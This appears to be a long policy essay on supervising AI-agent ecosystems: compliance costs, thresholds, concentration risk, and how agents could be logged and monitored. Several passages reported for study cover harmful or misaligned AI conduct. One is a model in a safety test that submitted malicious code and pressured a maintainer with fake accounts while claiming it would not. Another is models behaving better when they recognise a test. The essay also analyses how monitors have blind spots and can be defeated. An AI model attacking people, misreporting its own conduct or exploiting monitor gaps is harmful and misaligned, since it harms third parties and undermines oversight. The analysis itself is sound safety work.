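Some compliance costs are the same for companies of every size. If a rule costs $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 million spends 20% of it on compliance, while a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02%. Few companies have profit margins as high as 20%, so the smaller one would probably have to raise its prices, find investors willing to cover its losses, or close. The larger one might complain about the rule and still gain from it, because it would have fewer competitors.

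Costs that grow with a company do not have this effect. If the rule cost 1% of revenue instead, the two companies would pay $100,000 and $100 million, and neither would gain on the other. Most rules impose both kinds of cost. With a fixed cost F, revenue R, and other costs that take a constant share v of revenue, the burden is

F/R + v.

The objection is about the first term, which is large for a new company and shrinks towards zero as the company grows.

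### Which costs would be fixed for agents

Suppose a supervisor requires companies to register each agent's identity, keep logs, report incidents and run a yearly stress test. This table uses invented costs to compare a company that runs 1,000 agents with one that runs a million:

| Requirement | Fixed cost | Extra cost per agent | Total per agent, 1,000 agents | Total per agent, 1 million agents |
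|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity registration | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Logging | $50,000 | $2.00 | $52.00 | $2.05 |
| Incident reports | $100,000 | $0.50 | $100.50 | $0.60 |
| Stress test | $300,000 | $0 | $300.00 | $0.30 |
| All four | $450,000 | $3.50 | $453.50 | $3.95 |

Registration costs grow with the number of agents. Logging requires software that a company sets up once and storage that grows with activity. Incident reporting requires somebody to be on call even in a year when nothing goes wrong. A stress test costs about the same whether the agent has one customer or a million, and in this example it makes up two-thirds of the small company's bill. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* also describes stress testing as a significant fixed cost for banks and their supervisors.

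A supervisor could spare small companies most of the cost of compliance by testing only the few most widely used models, because it can learn much from them about how the whole system would cope under stress.

The agent marketplaces that Tomašev and colleagues propose would combine both kinds of cost. Deposits and fees for harm would grow with an agent's activity, but certifying resistance to attack would be a fixed cost for each design. They also note that many agents may be copies of one base model. A company with a million copies might then need one certificate, while a company with ten designs would need ten. Charging per design would therefore discourage variety even within a company.

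### What small banks spend

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of American state regulators, surveys community banks every year about their compliance costs. The St. Louis Fed's *Scale Matters* (2016) analysed the answers of 469 banks for 2014. Compliance took up an average of 8.7% of non-interest expenses at banks with less than $100 million in assets, compared with 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. Staff accounted for more than 60% of compliance spending in every size group.

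These costs were only partly fixed. The smallest banks spent an average of $163,800 on compliance. The largest spent an average of $1.8 million, 11 times as much, although their total expenses were about 33 times as large. A straight line through these two averages implies a fixed cost of about $113,000 per bank plus 2.7% of its expenses. By that rough estimate, the fixed part was about 70% of a small bank's compliance bill and 6% of a large one's.

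The economists found no sign that the larger banks spent less because they complied less carefully. They checked confidential supervisory ratings of each bank's management, and the larger banks had, if anything, better ratings.

A later analysis, reported in CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report*, found a smaller gap. Across more than 1,000 responses from 2014 to 2016, the share was nearly 10% at the smallest banks and just over 5% at the largest. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) used ten years of surveys to compare the smallest quarter of banks with the largest. Depending on the year, the smallest attributed 11% to 15.5% of their staff costs to compliance, and the largest 5.6% to 9.6%. The gap was widest for consultants. It was statistically significant every year for every kind of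 expense except legal costs, where it was significant in only one year.

The banks reported all these figures themselves. Only about one bank in ten answered the surveys Siems used, and a small bank that wants lighter rules has a reason to exaggerate. Siems also found that the smallest banks were less profitable in most years, but did not claim that compliance costs were the cause.

Banks can exaggerate the costs they report more easily than they can exaggerate what they do to avoid a rule. The Dodd–Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, imposed extra rules on banks with more than $10 billion in assets and more on those above $50 billion. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) estimates the cost of these rules from the number of banks that stayed just below each threshold. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the estimate was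 about $4.2 million a year, or roughly half a percent of profits. Estimates based on banks' own reports were usually much larger. These banks were bigger than those in the community bank surveys and faced different rules, so the comparison can't correct the survey figures, but it is a good reason to treat them as upper estimates.

### Where mid-sized firms pay most

Across the American economy, the smallest firms do not seem to bear the heaviest compliance burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely they relate to regulation. It combined these ratings with official pay data from about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance. The average was 1.34% by the paper's narrowest definition and 3.33% by a broad one that includes tax work.

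The share was highest at firms with about 500 employees, where it was 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest. The smallest firms' share was therefore about a fifth lower than that of the largest. Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise up to 500 employees to rules that exempt small firms, and the fall above that size to economies of scale, since large firms can give the work to specialists. They found no evidence that lenient enforcement played a part.

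But they measured only the ongoing costs of existing firms. They left out outside lawyers and accountants, and did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which a start-up has to pay before it earns anything. A founder who read the rules and gave up would not appear in the data.

The 500-employee figure should not be applied to agents. A company with 30 employees could supply the AI agents that handle bookings for half of a country's hospitals. An exemption based on staff numbers would then leave out one of the companies a supervisor most needs to watch.

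### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in May 2018. The GDPR's effects are a closer guide to the effects of regulating agents than those of bank rules, because the GDPR applied to software companies and their suppliers.

For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, appearing as a French user, and recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. A week after GDPR enforcement began, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, particularly Google and Facebook. By the end of the year both changes had disappeared overall, but in advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised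 most, concentration was still 6.3% higher than before enforcement.

The customers made these choices, and the vendors' compliance costs may have had little to do with them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may prefer a large vendor because its product is better or because it seems less likely to get them into legal trouble. Hospitals might respond to a rule on agents in the same way. Exempting small vendors would not prevent this, and it could push hospitals further towards large vendors if their lawyers took the exemption as a warning.

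The recovery by December is not entirely reassuring either. Regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors because nobody was enforcing the law. The number of vendors per site had also been growing for years, which makes it hard to say what would have happened without the GDPR.

The evidence on app developers is more disputed. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, while the arrival of new ones fell by half. A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google itself removed many of them. Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove apps that did not meet a minimum technical standard. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a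 single day, over a month before GDPR enforcement began, and Apple's store had no similar drop.

The critique weakens the count of departures more than the rest of the evidence. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* (2022) reports that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app already developed. Google's purge can't explain those answers, though developers, like bankers, may exaggerate. The apps that left had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. The loss of new apps probably mattered more, since the number that became successful fell by over 40%.

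New companies also need investors. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports that in the year after enforcement began, the number of monthly venture capital deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to US deals, and by 30.3% for companies no more than three years old. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) reports a follow-up finding that American investors accounted for the fall. They led 21% fewer EU deals relative to US deals, while European investors did not cut back significantly, and the effect weakened over time.

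A fall in European deals relative to American ones could mean that American technology was booming. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) therefore also compares industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. Funding rounds with American but no European investors still fell by 19.2% in the data-heavy European industries, which makes it more likely that the law was responsible.

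The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which many of these companies sold or relied on for advertising, so its effects go well beyond paperwork. A duty to register agents would not take away anything a company sells. The main lesson for agents is that companies without a track record with customers or investors are vulnerable.

### Rules aimed at the largest firms

Supporters of macroprudential supervision reply that its strictest rules apply to the largest firms. American bank supervisors require extra capital from the few banks they consider most important to the world economy, and they exempt banks with less than $100 billion in assets from their stress test. Large companies have also fought designation for stricter supervision, as MetLife did in court. At the Senate Banking Committee hearing *Financial Stability Oversight Council Nonbank Designation* (2019), the economist Douglas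 Holtz-Eakin testified that AIG had reported saving about $150 million when it lost its designation.

Designation can still help the company it burdens. Paul Schott Stevens, who then led the fund managers' trade body, told the same hearing that designating particular companies can reduce competition and increase moral hazard, the temptation to take risks when others will bear the losses. If lenders think the government would rescue a designated company, they will lend to it at lower interest rates. A designated model vendor could also gain customers, because cautious hospitals might treat close supervision as an endorsement.

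Strict rules for large firms can increase their market share, according to a simulation by Alvero and colleagues. They compared the American banking system with and without the costs of the Dodd–Frank Act. Banks with more than $50 billion in assets faced the strictest rules but ended up with a larger share of the market. Some mid-sized banks stopped growing to avoid the rules, and fewer small banks entered because the costs made banks of every size less valuable. The simulation does not include the benefits of preventing crises, and the costs to the wider economy were modest. But it shows that a supervisor cannot protect small competitors just by setting stricter rules for large ones.

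### Thresholds and the firms that stay below them

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt them until they reach a certain size, but this gives them a reason to stop growing. Suppose a rule costs $2 million a year to follow and applies only to companies with at least $50 million in revenue, and profits before that cost are 20% of revenue. A company just below the threshold makes about $10 million in profit. If it grows just past the threshold, its profit drops to about $8 million, and it needs $60 million in revenue to get back to $10 million.

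Banks do respond in this way. Alvero and colleagues found more banks than expected just below $10 billion and $50 billion, but no such bunching before the Dodd–Frank Act or at round numbers with no legal importance. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below a threshold increased assets and loans more slowly. Other banks grow past the threshold instead. *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026) found that some banks near an important threshold grew faster than usual, mainly by merging. A threshold meant to protect small competitors can therefore encourage them to merge with each other.

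In 2019, American regulators replaced the threshold at $50 billion with a series of smaller steps, including ones at $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed found less bunching below $50 billion afterwards, and about twice as many banks growing past it. Banks began to bunch below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Several still crossed the new thresholds, so the rules slowed growth but did not stop it.

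Smaller steps help because companies gain less by staying below each threshold. If the $2 million rule were split into four parts of $500,000 each, starting at revenues of $50 million, $60 million, $70 million and $80 million, a company would need only $2.5 million of extra revenue to cover the cost of each step.

With agents, bunching just below a threshold could be useful if the supervisor based the threshold on the right measure. A bank that stays small to avoid a rule may turn away good borrowers. But if stricter duties began when one model ran 30% of a country's hospital booking agents, a vendor that stopped at 29% would leave room for other models, which is what the supervisor wants.

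A threshold based on market share would also avoid a problem that Ball points out. Rules that apply above a fixed level of model capability or computing power cover only the leading companies at first, but as the technology improves they also cover smaller ones that may be unable to comply. Market shares can't all rise together, so however fast models improve, no more than three can each have over 30% of a market.

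### Sharing the fixed cost

A government can also pay some of the fixed costs once. Suppose 100 small companies would each spend $300,000 a year building and running their own stress test, or $30 million in total. If a public body built one test environment for $5 million a year and each company spent $20,000 to connect its agents, the total would be $7 million. Free logging software and a standard form for incident reports would also reduce each company's costs.

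Private suppliers would probably offer some of this. Johnson and colleagues found that websites' use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled after the GDPR, while most other kinds of vendor lost customers at first. But private suppliers charge for compliance tools, and may well give their largest customers a discount.

Shared tools can become a common exposure. If every agent has to check its identity with one public service before it acts, an outage of that service stops all of them, even if they run on different models. It would be safer to publish a common standard and let several independent services meet it. Logging software that loses its connection should store records locally until the connection returns, so that the agents can keep working.

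### When safety rules raise the shared risk

In most industries, losing small competitors leads to higher prices and fewer new products. With AI agents, it can also increase the risk that the rules are meant to reduce. If compliance costs drive out the smaller model developers, their customers move to the remaining models, and each fault in those models then affects more agents at once.

A rough calculation shows how much safer the rules would have to make the surviving models. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the share of agents on each model, and let

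H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

Economists call H the Herfindahl index and use it to measure how concentrated a market is. If faults are independent and harm grows with the square of the number of failures, as in the earlier examples, expected harm is roughly proportional to p × H, where p is each model's small chance of failing on a given day. A rule that makes faults rarer reduces p, but if it also drives out suppliers, it raises H.

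Suppose two models each run 30% of the agents and eight smaller ones each run 5%, so H is 0.20. If all eight small developers close and the two large ones divide their customers equally, H rises to 0.50, and the rules must make faults 60% rarer to return expected harm to its original level. If only four of the eight close, H rises to 0.33, and faults must become about 40% rarer.

Losing only the smallest suppliers matters much less at first. If developers holding 3.3% of the market exited, as in the app study, and their customers moved to the two leaders, H would rise by about a tenth. The greater danger is that no new firms replace them, since one of those firms might have grown to 20% of the market.

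The effect also depends on what kind of company closes. Many small companies build their agents on another company's model. If ten competitors use the same model, they all share its risks, and losing nine of them would leave that shared risk almost unchanged, provided their customers kept using the same model. Losing a single independent model developer could do more damage.

The same calculation supports lighter rules for small developers. A model's contribution to expected harm is its chance of failing multiplied by the square of its market share. A model with 5% of the market could fail 36 times as often as one with 30% and contribute the same expected harm to the system. Its customers would hardly accept that failure rate, so every developer needs to meet some basic standard. But the extra duties meant to protect the system should depend heavily on how many agents use the model.

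### Rules that reward diversity

A supervisor could make diversity profitable by charging vendors a levy per agent that rises with market share. Suppose there are a million agents, and the yearly levy on each is $10 multiplied by its model's share of the market. A model with 30% would pay $3 per agent, or $900,000. One with 5% would pay 50 cents per agent, or $25,000. In the market with two large models and eight small ones, the levy would raise $2 million a year, nine-tenths of it from the two leaders, and the money could help pay for the shared test environment.

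The supervisor could also reward the agents' owners for being able to switch models. A hospital that could switch within an hour, for example, might have to run fewer tests of its own. Requiring essential services to keep a backup that runs on a different model could bring smaller developers some customers, but they would gain nothing if all the hospitals chose the same two large vendors. The supervisor could therefore require even fewer tests from hospitals that chose a less common model.

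All these rewards depend on the supervisor being able to tell a different model from a renamed copy. Otherwise, a vendor could divide its customers equally among eight copies of one model and pay an eighth of the levy. The supervisor could require vendors to disclose which model theirs came from, and could check by giving both models the same difficult tasks and measuring how often they make the same mistakes. Models that usually make the same mistakes would count as one for the levy.

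## Whether agents are easier to observe than banks

A supervisor has to see what agents run on and what they do to tell a renamed copy of a model from a new one, or to know when to trip a circuit breaker. The proponents' main reply is that agents are far easier to observe than banks.

### Why agents should be easy to watch

An agent acts by sending messages to other software. To move a hospital appointment, for example, it sends the booking system a patient number, the old time and the new one. The booking system can record the message, check who sent it, refuse it, or limit how many messages it accepts per minute. Engineers can also save the agent's state, copy it, and run it again with one thing changed. Instrumentation means building a system so that people can record, measure, trace and replay what it does.

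Supervisors can copy an AI agent and rerun it under different conditions, but they cannot rerun September 2008 with Lehman Brothers holding twice the capital. Agents' electronic records are less of an advantage, because banks have kept such records for decades. In 2008 both sides of a derivatives contract had a copy of it, but no law required them to send those copies to anyone who could add them up. Agents will be easier to observe in practice only if their records reach the supervisor.

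Proponents can quote Tomašev and colleagues, who write that a system of many agents may prove "a more governable substrate" because an overseer could regulate the messages and payments between agents, which are visible from outside, without understanding what goes on inside any of them. But they are comparing many agents with one extremely capable AI system, not with banks. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues also warn that nobody may be able to see the whole system, because different people and organisations control the agents.

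In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe the equipment needed to observe agents. They compare training an agent to behave well to teaching someone to drive, and their own proposals to number plates, traffic lights and speed cameras. An agent ID would label one running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same model can have different owners, tools and instructions. The ID could be linked to the owner's legal identity, which a trusted intermediary would keep private unless there was a good reason to reveal it. If an agent divided a harmful job among helpers it had created, the helpers' IDs would lead back to that agent.

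Chan and colleagues also propose giving agents their own channels into online services. If malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, a hotel could close its agent channel and keep taking bookings from people. Closing the channel would do little if most agents used the one meant for people, and an ID is useless if nobody recognises it. Other tools work even if only one company adopts them. For example, a company can review its own agents' actions or build a way to undo them.

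Financial regulation has a more ambitious version of the same idea. In *Embedded supervision*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Auer (2019) looks at markets that run on a shared digital ledger. Supervisors could check compliance by reading the ledger instead of asking firms for reports. If a bank's loans and debts existed as tokens on ledgers, software could add them up and check the bank's capital automatically. Cryptography could let the supervisor verify a total without seeing the individual transactions.

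Auer recognizes that a firm under this kind of supervision has a reason to alter its ledger entries, so the people who verify them must stand to lose more than a cheat would pay them. If rewriting last week's transactions would save a bank €2 million, it might be able to bribe verifiers who would forfeit €1 million, but not those who would forfeit €3 million. A stricter rule makes cheating more profitable, so the supervisor must also raise the verifiers' stake.

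A ledger can also prove that a token representing a house changed hands without proving that the house exists. Auer leaves that proof to the legal system and to institutions such as land registries. Similarly, a log can prove that an agent sent the instruction to cancel an appointment, but not that the patient heard about it.

### Measurement, simulation and replay

AI companies already measure on a large scale how people use their models. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model classify nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its service. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as e-mailing a customer. But even Anthropic, which is better placed than any supervisor to observe these agents, could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same task, because customers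 build the agents themselves.

Researchers can also build a whole market and experiment on it without harming real customers. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is an open-source simulation in which some agents shop on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses, from search to payment. The customers are invented, so the researchers know what each one wants and can measure how far the agents fall short of the best possible deal. The agents tended strongly to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded sellers for speed much more than for quality.

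The best demonstration of replay followed an accident in July 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute says no harm resulted. The institute then replayed the scenario under changed conditions and published the results that October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

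In one replay, the institute told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, which counts against the explanation that it had mistaken the target for part of the test. When the institute asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Investigators who relied on those answers would have expected much better behavior. Bank examiners have to rely heavily on questioning people, and they cannot check the answers by running the bank again.

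### How many agents a supervisor could see

In each of these cases, one organisation had the access it needed to study the system, but a supervisor would have to watch agents that belong to thousands of owners. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a survey, and it documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025.

| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents out of 30 |
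|---|---|
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| Stable identifiers that websites can check | 7 |
| Cryptographic signature on each request | 1 |
| No usage monitoring, or only warnings about usage limits | 12 |
| Web traffic that imitates an ordinary person's browser | 6 |
| No documented practice of disclosing that it is an AI | 21 |

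By this count, websites could reliably identify fewer than a quarter of the agents. The true position may be better, because Staufer and colleagues worked mainly from public documents and did not test the agents, and developers may keep records they have never described. It may also be worse, because the researchers chose well-known products and left out agents that companies build for their own use. They also counted products, so they did not measure what share of running agents carry an identifier.

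Some developers have commercial reasons to keep their agents anonymous, since a website that recognises an agent can turn it away. Browser Use advertises that its agent gets past bot-blocking systems. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone is no different from a human assistant doing so. Developers could already identify their agents if they wanted to, so better technology won't settle this dispute.

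One of the Index's findings favours the proponents. Almost all of the 30 agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. This concentration makes a shared fault dangerous, but it also means that three companies' servers handle most of these agents' requests, so a supervisor could learn a lot from those companies' records.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to a customer through vendors' records, without registering every agent in advance. An investigator who comes across a suspicious agent puts a distinctive marker in the text it reads, and the vendor searches its records for that marker. Exact phrases worked almost perfectly as markers when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who filter or reword what their agents read, the paper proposes putting the marker in the meaning of the text, so that removing it also makes the agent worse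 at its task.

This approach works only if a vendor has records to search. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, where no outside company sees the requests. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) therefore also considers what hardware and software suppliers could contribute. A cloud company could report that a customer was running 5,000 copies of a model, but it could not report what the copies were doing without reading the customer's data.

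A legal duty to keep logs would mostly bind companies willing to obey it. That is less of a problem for accidents, such as a bad update that stops every hospital's booking agent, because hospitals would comply, but it is a serious problem for fraud and deliberate attacks. Voluntary labels may even attract untrustworthy companies. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that websites displaying a privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it.

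Borders and privacy would limit coverage further. American companies developed 21 of the 30 agents and Chinese companies 5, so a European supervisor would need records from companies in other jurisdictions. A full log of a hospital's agents would reveal its patients' illnesses. Auer's method of checking only totals would protect patients' privacy, but a total would not show which message started a failure.

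Partial log coverage could be enough for a supervisor to detect a failure but not to explain it. Suppose a failure passes through five agents in turn, and each has an independent 60% chance of keeping usable logs. The chance that at least one of them kept logs is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. But investigators need logs from all five to trace the failure back step by step, and the chance of having them is 0.6⁵, or 8%. That chance rises to 59% if each agent has a 90% chance of keeping logs, and to 95% if each has a 99% chance.

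### Why records do not explain themselves

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies lost about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of them over the next twenty. Exchanges had recorded every trade in this "flash crash", but the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to publish a report explaining it. The report centred on an investment firm's automated program for selling $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader in London, whom the report had not mentioned, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel.

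Tomašev and colleagues cite the flash crash as a warning of what fast-moving agents could do to the wider economy. The crash also shows the risk of relying on records, because investigators had to combine data from many exchanges, and a list of trades does not show why anyone made them.

Within weeks, the SEC proposed recording every order in American shares and options, including cancelled ones, in a single database called the Consolidated Audit Trail. It adopted the rule in 2012. The exchanges replaced their contractor in 2019 after missed deadlines, and brokers did not begin reporting until 2020. Critics have attacked the database as too expensive and as surveillance of ordinary investors. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring brokers to report customers' names, addresses and birth years, and a federal appeals court threw out its plan for sharing the database's costs.

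That project had advantages that a supervisor of agents would lack. The SEC already had legal authority over the exchanges and brokers, and a stock order is simple to record, with a price, a quantity and a time. An agent's action can be almost anything software can do. If full recording took ten years for shares, a supervisor that needs complete agent logs before it can do anything useful may wait just as long.

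Investigators could replay a failure involving agents with a suspected cause removed and see whether it still happens, which nobody could do in 2010. Vaid used this method to trace much of the first-round cheating in his teams of agents to one sentence in their instructions. To make replay possible outside a laboratory, Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that include each agent's instructions, its tool use and the state of its environment, so that investigators could reconstruct the chain of events.

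Even with such logs, investigators can replay a failure accurately only if they can restore the conditions that produced it. The vendor may have withdrawn that version of the model. If the failure involved agents with forty owners, all forty would have to cooperate. Models also give varying answers, so one rerun proves little. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, and investigators think that changing its instructions would halve that rate. They would need about 430 runs with each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Those runs are affordable for one agent but might be very expensive for an ecosystem of 10,000.

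*Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect how it reached its decision. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) are even less hopeful in *The Agentic Regulator*. They class generative AI as a complex system whose interacting parts make it hard to observe and control, which is close to the opposite of "a more governable substrate". Yet they also propose that regulators run their own agents to read anonymised data from many financial firms and look for dangerous patterns. These positions are compatible, because a regulator could notice that many firms' trading agents had started selling together without being able to predict what the agents would do next.

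### Behaviour that changes under observation

Being observed can also change behaviour. Some banks shrink their balance sheets just before reporting dates, and agents may likewise stay just below a known threshold or behave better in a test. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore cannot show whether they became safer or better at recognising tests.

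This weakens the evidence from simulations and replays more than the evidence from logs of ordinary use. A supervisor can respond by comparing the two and by making its checks harder to predict. Nagaraj and Lee work out how to time these checks. Suppose twelve monitors each look at an agent once an hour. If they all look at the same moment, the agent goes unwatched for an hour. If they take turns, one every five minutes, the longest gap is five minutes, but the agent could learn the timetable. Adding a random delay within each turn makes the gaps unpredictable and keeps them to ten minutes at most. All three schedules gather evidence at the same average rate, so the random delay has very little downside.

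### The limits of detection

A supervisor that sees a fault still has to stop it in time. Nagaraj and Lee study this with a model in which an agent's behaviour starts to drift towards a limit while monitors take occasional, imprecise readings. The average time to detect the drift is

Δ × [½ + ln(1/α)/I],

where Δ is the time between readings, α is the tolerance for false alarms and I measures how much each reading reveals. Supervision works if this delay, plus the time needed to react, is shorter than the time the agent takes to reach the limit.

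In their example, a trading agent will break its borrowing limit in 20 seconds. With ten readings a second, α = 0.001 and I = 0.2, detection takes about 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. With one reading every 30 seconds, detection takes over 17 minutes. Even a very precise monitor can therefore be useless if it takes readings too rarely.

Some violations are invisible at any speed. Suppose the monitors count how many files a coding agent deletes but not which files. The agent goes on deleting 20 files a day, but switches from scratch copies to the live system. If the first number in each pair below stands for the count and the second for the target, the monitors respond to h = (1, 0) and the behaviour has changed by v = (0, 1), so what they register is

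h · v = (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0.

Nagaraj and Lee prove that if a change also has no later effect on anything the monitors read, adding monitors of the same kind, or making them faster or more precise, will never reveal it. Only a monitor that reads something else, in this case the file names, can do so.

Monitors can also share a blind spot, much as agents can share a faulty model, and the same formula for correlated errors applies. If the correlation between any two monitors' errors is 0.5, averaging ten monitors' readings reduces the variance of the error by 45%, and no number of monitors can reduce it by more than half. Five monitors that all read the same log are barely better than one, and falsifying that log would defeat all five.

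An attacker who takes over one monitor can shift the average of the monitors' readings by any amount. Using the median instead protects the result as long as fewer than half of the monitors are compromised, but detection takes about 57% longer.

### Events that leave no time to react

Nagaraj and Lee's doubts about circuit breakers rest on a result about irreversible events, such as a payment that nobody can recall. If such events occur at a rate of Λ a year, the chance of at least one in T years is

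1 − e^(−ΛT).

This formula has no term for the monitors, so the chance does not depend on how many there are or how quickly they react. At a rate of 0.02 a year, the chance over five years is 9.5%. Removing some of the agents' permissions so that the rate falls to 0.01 reduces the chance to 4.9%.

The result depends on the assumptions that the irreversible act is instantaneous, so no one can stop it partway, and that nothing the supervisor does while agents are running changes how often they attempt such acts. The formula follows almost immediately from these assumptions. The accompanying simulation cannot test the result, because it also draws the time of the catastrophe independently of the monitoring.

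Nagaraj and Lee discuss the case where the act does take time. If every export of patients' records has to wait ten minutes, a monitor that needs three minutes can stop a bad one. They count the waiting period as prevention because someone has to build it in beforehand. That is reasonable, but a delay stops a bad export only if someone notices the problem before the wait ends, so in this case prevention and monitoring work only together.

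The other assumption seems less realistic. Agents may show signs of trouble before they do something irreversible, and a supervisor that halts them at that point reduces the number of attempts. Suppose irreversible events occur at a rate of 0.02 a year, 80% of them follow at least ten minutes of visibly odd behaviour, and the supervisor stops half of those in time. The rate then falls by 40%, to 0.012. The formula still applies to the remaining events, including all those that come without warning. Nobody knows how common events without warning are among agents.

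Many industries already put their strictest controls before the irreversible step. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading desk, where a limit at the gateway to the exchange rejects an oversized order before it goes through. This suggests a better version of the proponents' reply, which is that agents may be only somewhat easier to understand than banks but much easier to restrict. An agent acts through software messages, and any system that can record a message can also block it, whereas a bank's loan officers and traders can make bad decisions in many ways that no gateway would catch.

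Stopping a failure also does not require understanding it. During the flash crash, an automatic safeguard paused trading in the most important futures contract for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that had gone through at absurd prices. Both steps came months before anyone published an explanation. They worked partly because share trades are easy to cancel, and other failures, such as a leaked medical record, are harder to undo.

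### Which objections observation answers

Better observation helps most in answering the objection that agent markets are too young for rules, because the supervisor can gather evidence from vendors' records and simulated markets before imposing any. Compliance might also cost small companies less if the supervisor took most of its data from a few vendors instead of requiring a separate report from everyone who builds an agent.

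Easier observation only partly answers the objection that supervisors have a poor record of foreseeing crises. A supervisor with a register of models could see a dangerous dependence forming, and with fast enough monitoring it could catch many faults early. But records cannot provide a history of ecosystem-wide collapses, because none has happened yet. Detection is also one of the weaker parts of the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature.

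Observing agents helps least with regulatory capture and inaction, because supervisors can know about problems and still fail to act on them, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors did with many of its problems. Published data would help outsiders notice such failures, but a system that can see and stop every agent is also more valuable to whoever gains control of it.

### Testing a supervisor with planted faults

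Researchers could measure whether observation works well enough. They could set up a pilot ecosystem with real companies' agents and artificial money and records, and have an independent team plant faults in it without telling the supervisor when or where. Central banks already do something similar for cybersecurity. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, hired testers attack the live systems of financial firms to find out whether the firms notice.

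Suppose the team planted 60 faults over six months. Some should be sudden, such as a bad update to a shared model, and others gradual, such as a cheat that spreads from agent to agent. Some should come from people who know exactly what the monitors read and have looked for what the monitors miss. The team would set a deadline for each fault beforehand, such as when it would affect a tenth of the agents or lead to the first irreversible act. A fault found after its deadline would count as missed.

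The score would also have to include false alarms, because a supervisor that halted everything once an hour would find most of the faults in time. The team could leave several weeks free of faults and count the alarms raised during them. The team could also check whether the supervisor had identified the right cause, which matters less for stopping a failure than for preventing the next one.

If the supervisor found 45 of the 60 faults in time, its true success rate on faults of this kind would probably be between 63% and 84%. Even if it found all 60 in time, its true failure rate could still be one in 20. The result would probably overstate how well the supervisor finds real faults, because people can only plant faults they have thought of.

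The experiment would be most informative if the team also planted the same faults in a second copy of the ecosystem with no supervisor, where each company watched only its own agents. If the companies found 20 of the 60 faults in time, the supervisor's 45 would be strong evidence that somebody should watch the whole ecosystem. If they found 42, the companies could do nearly as well without one.
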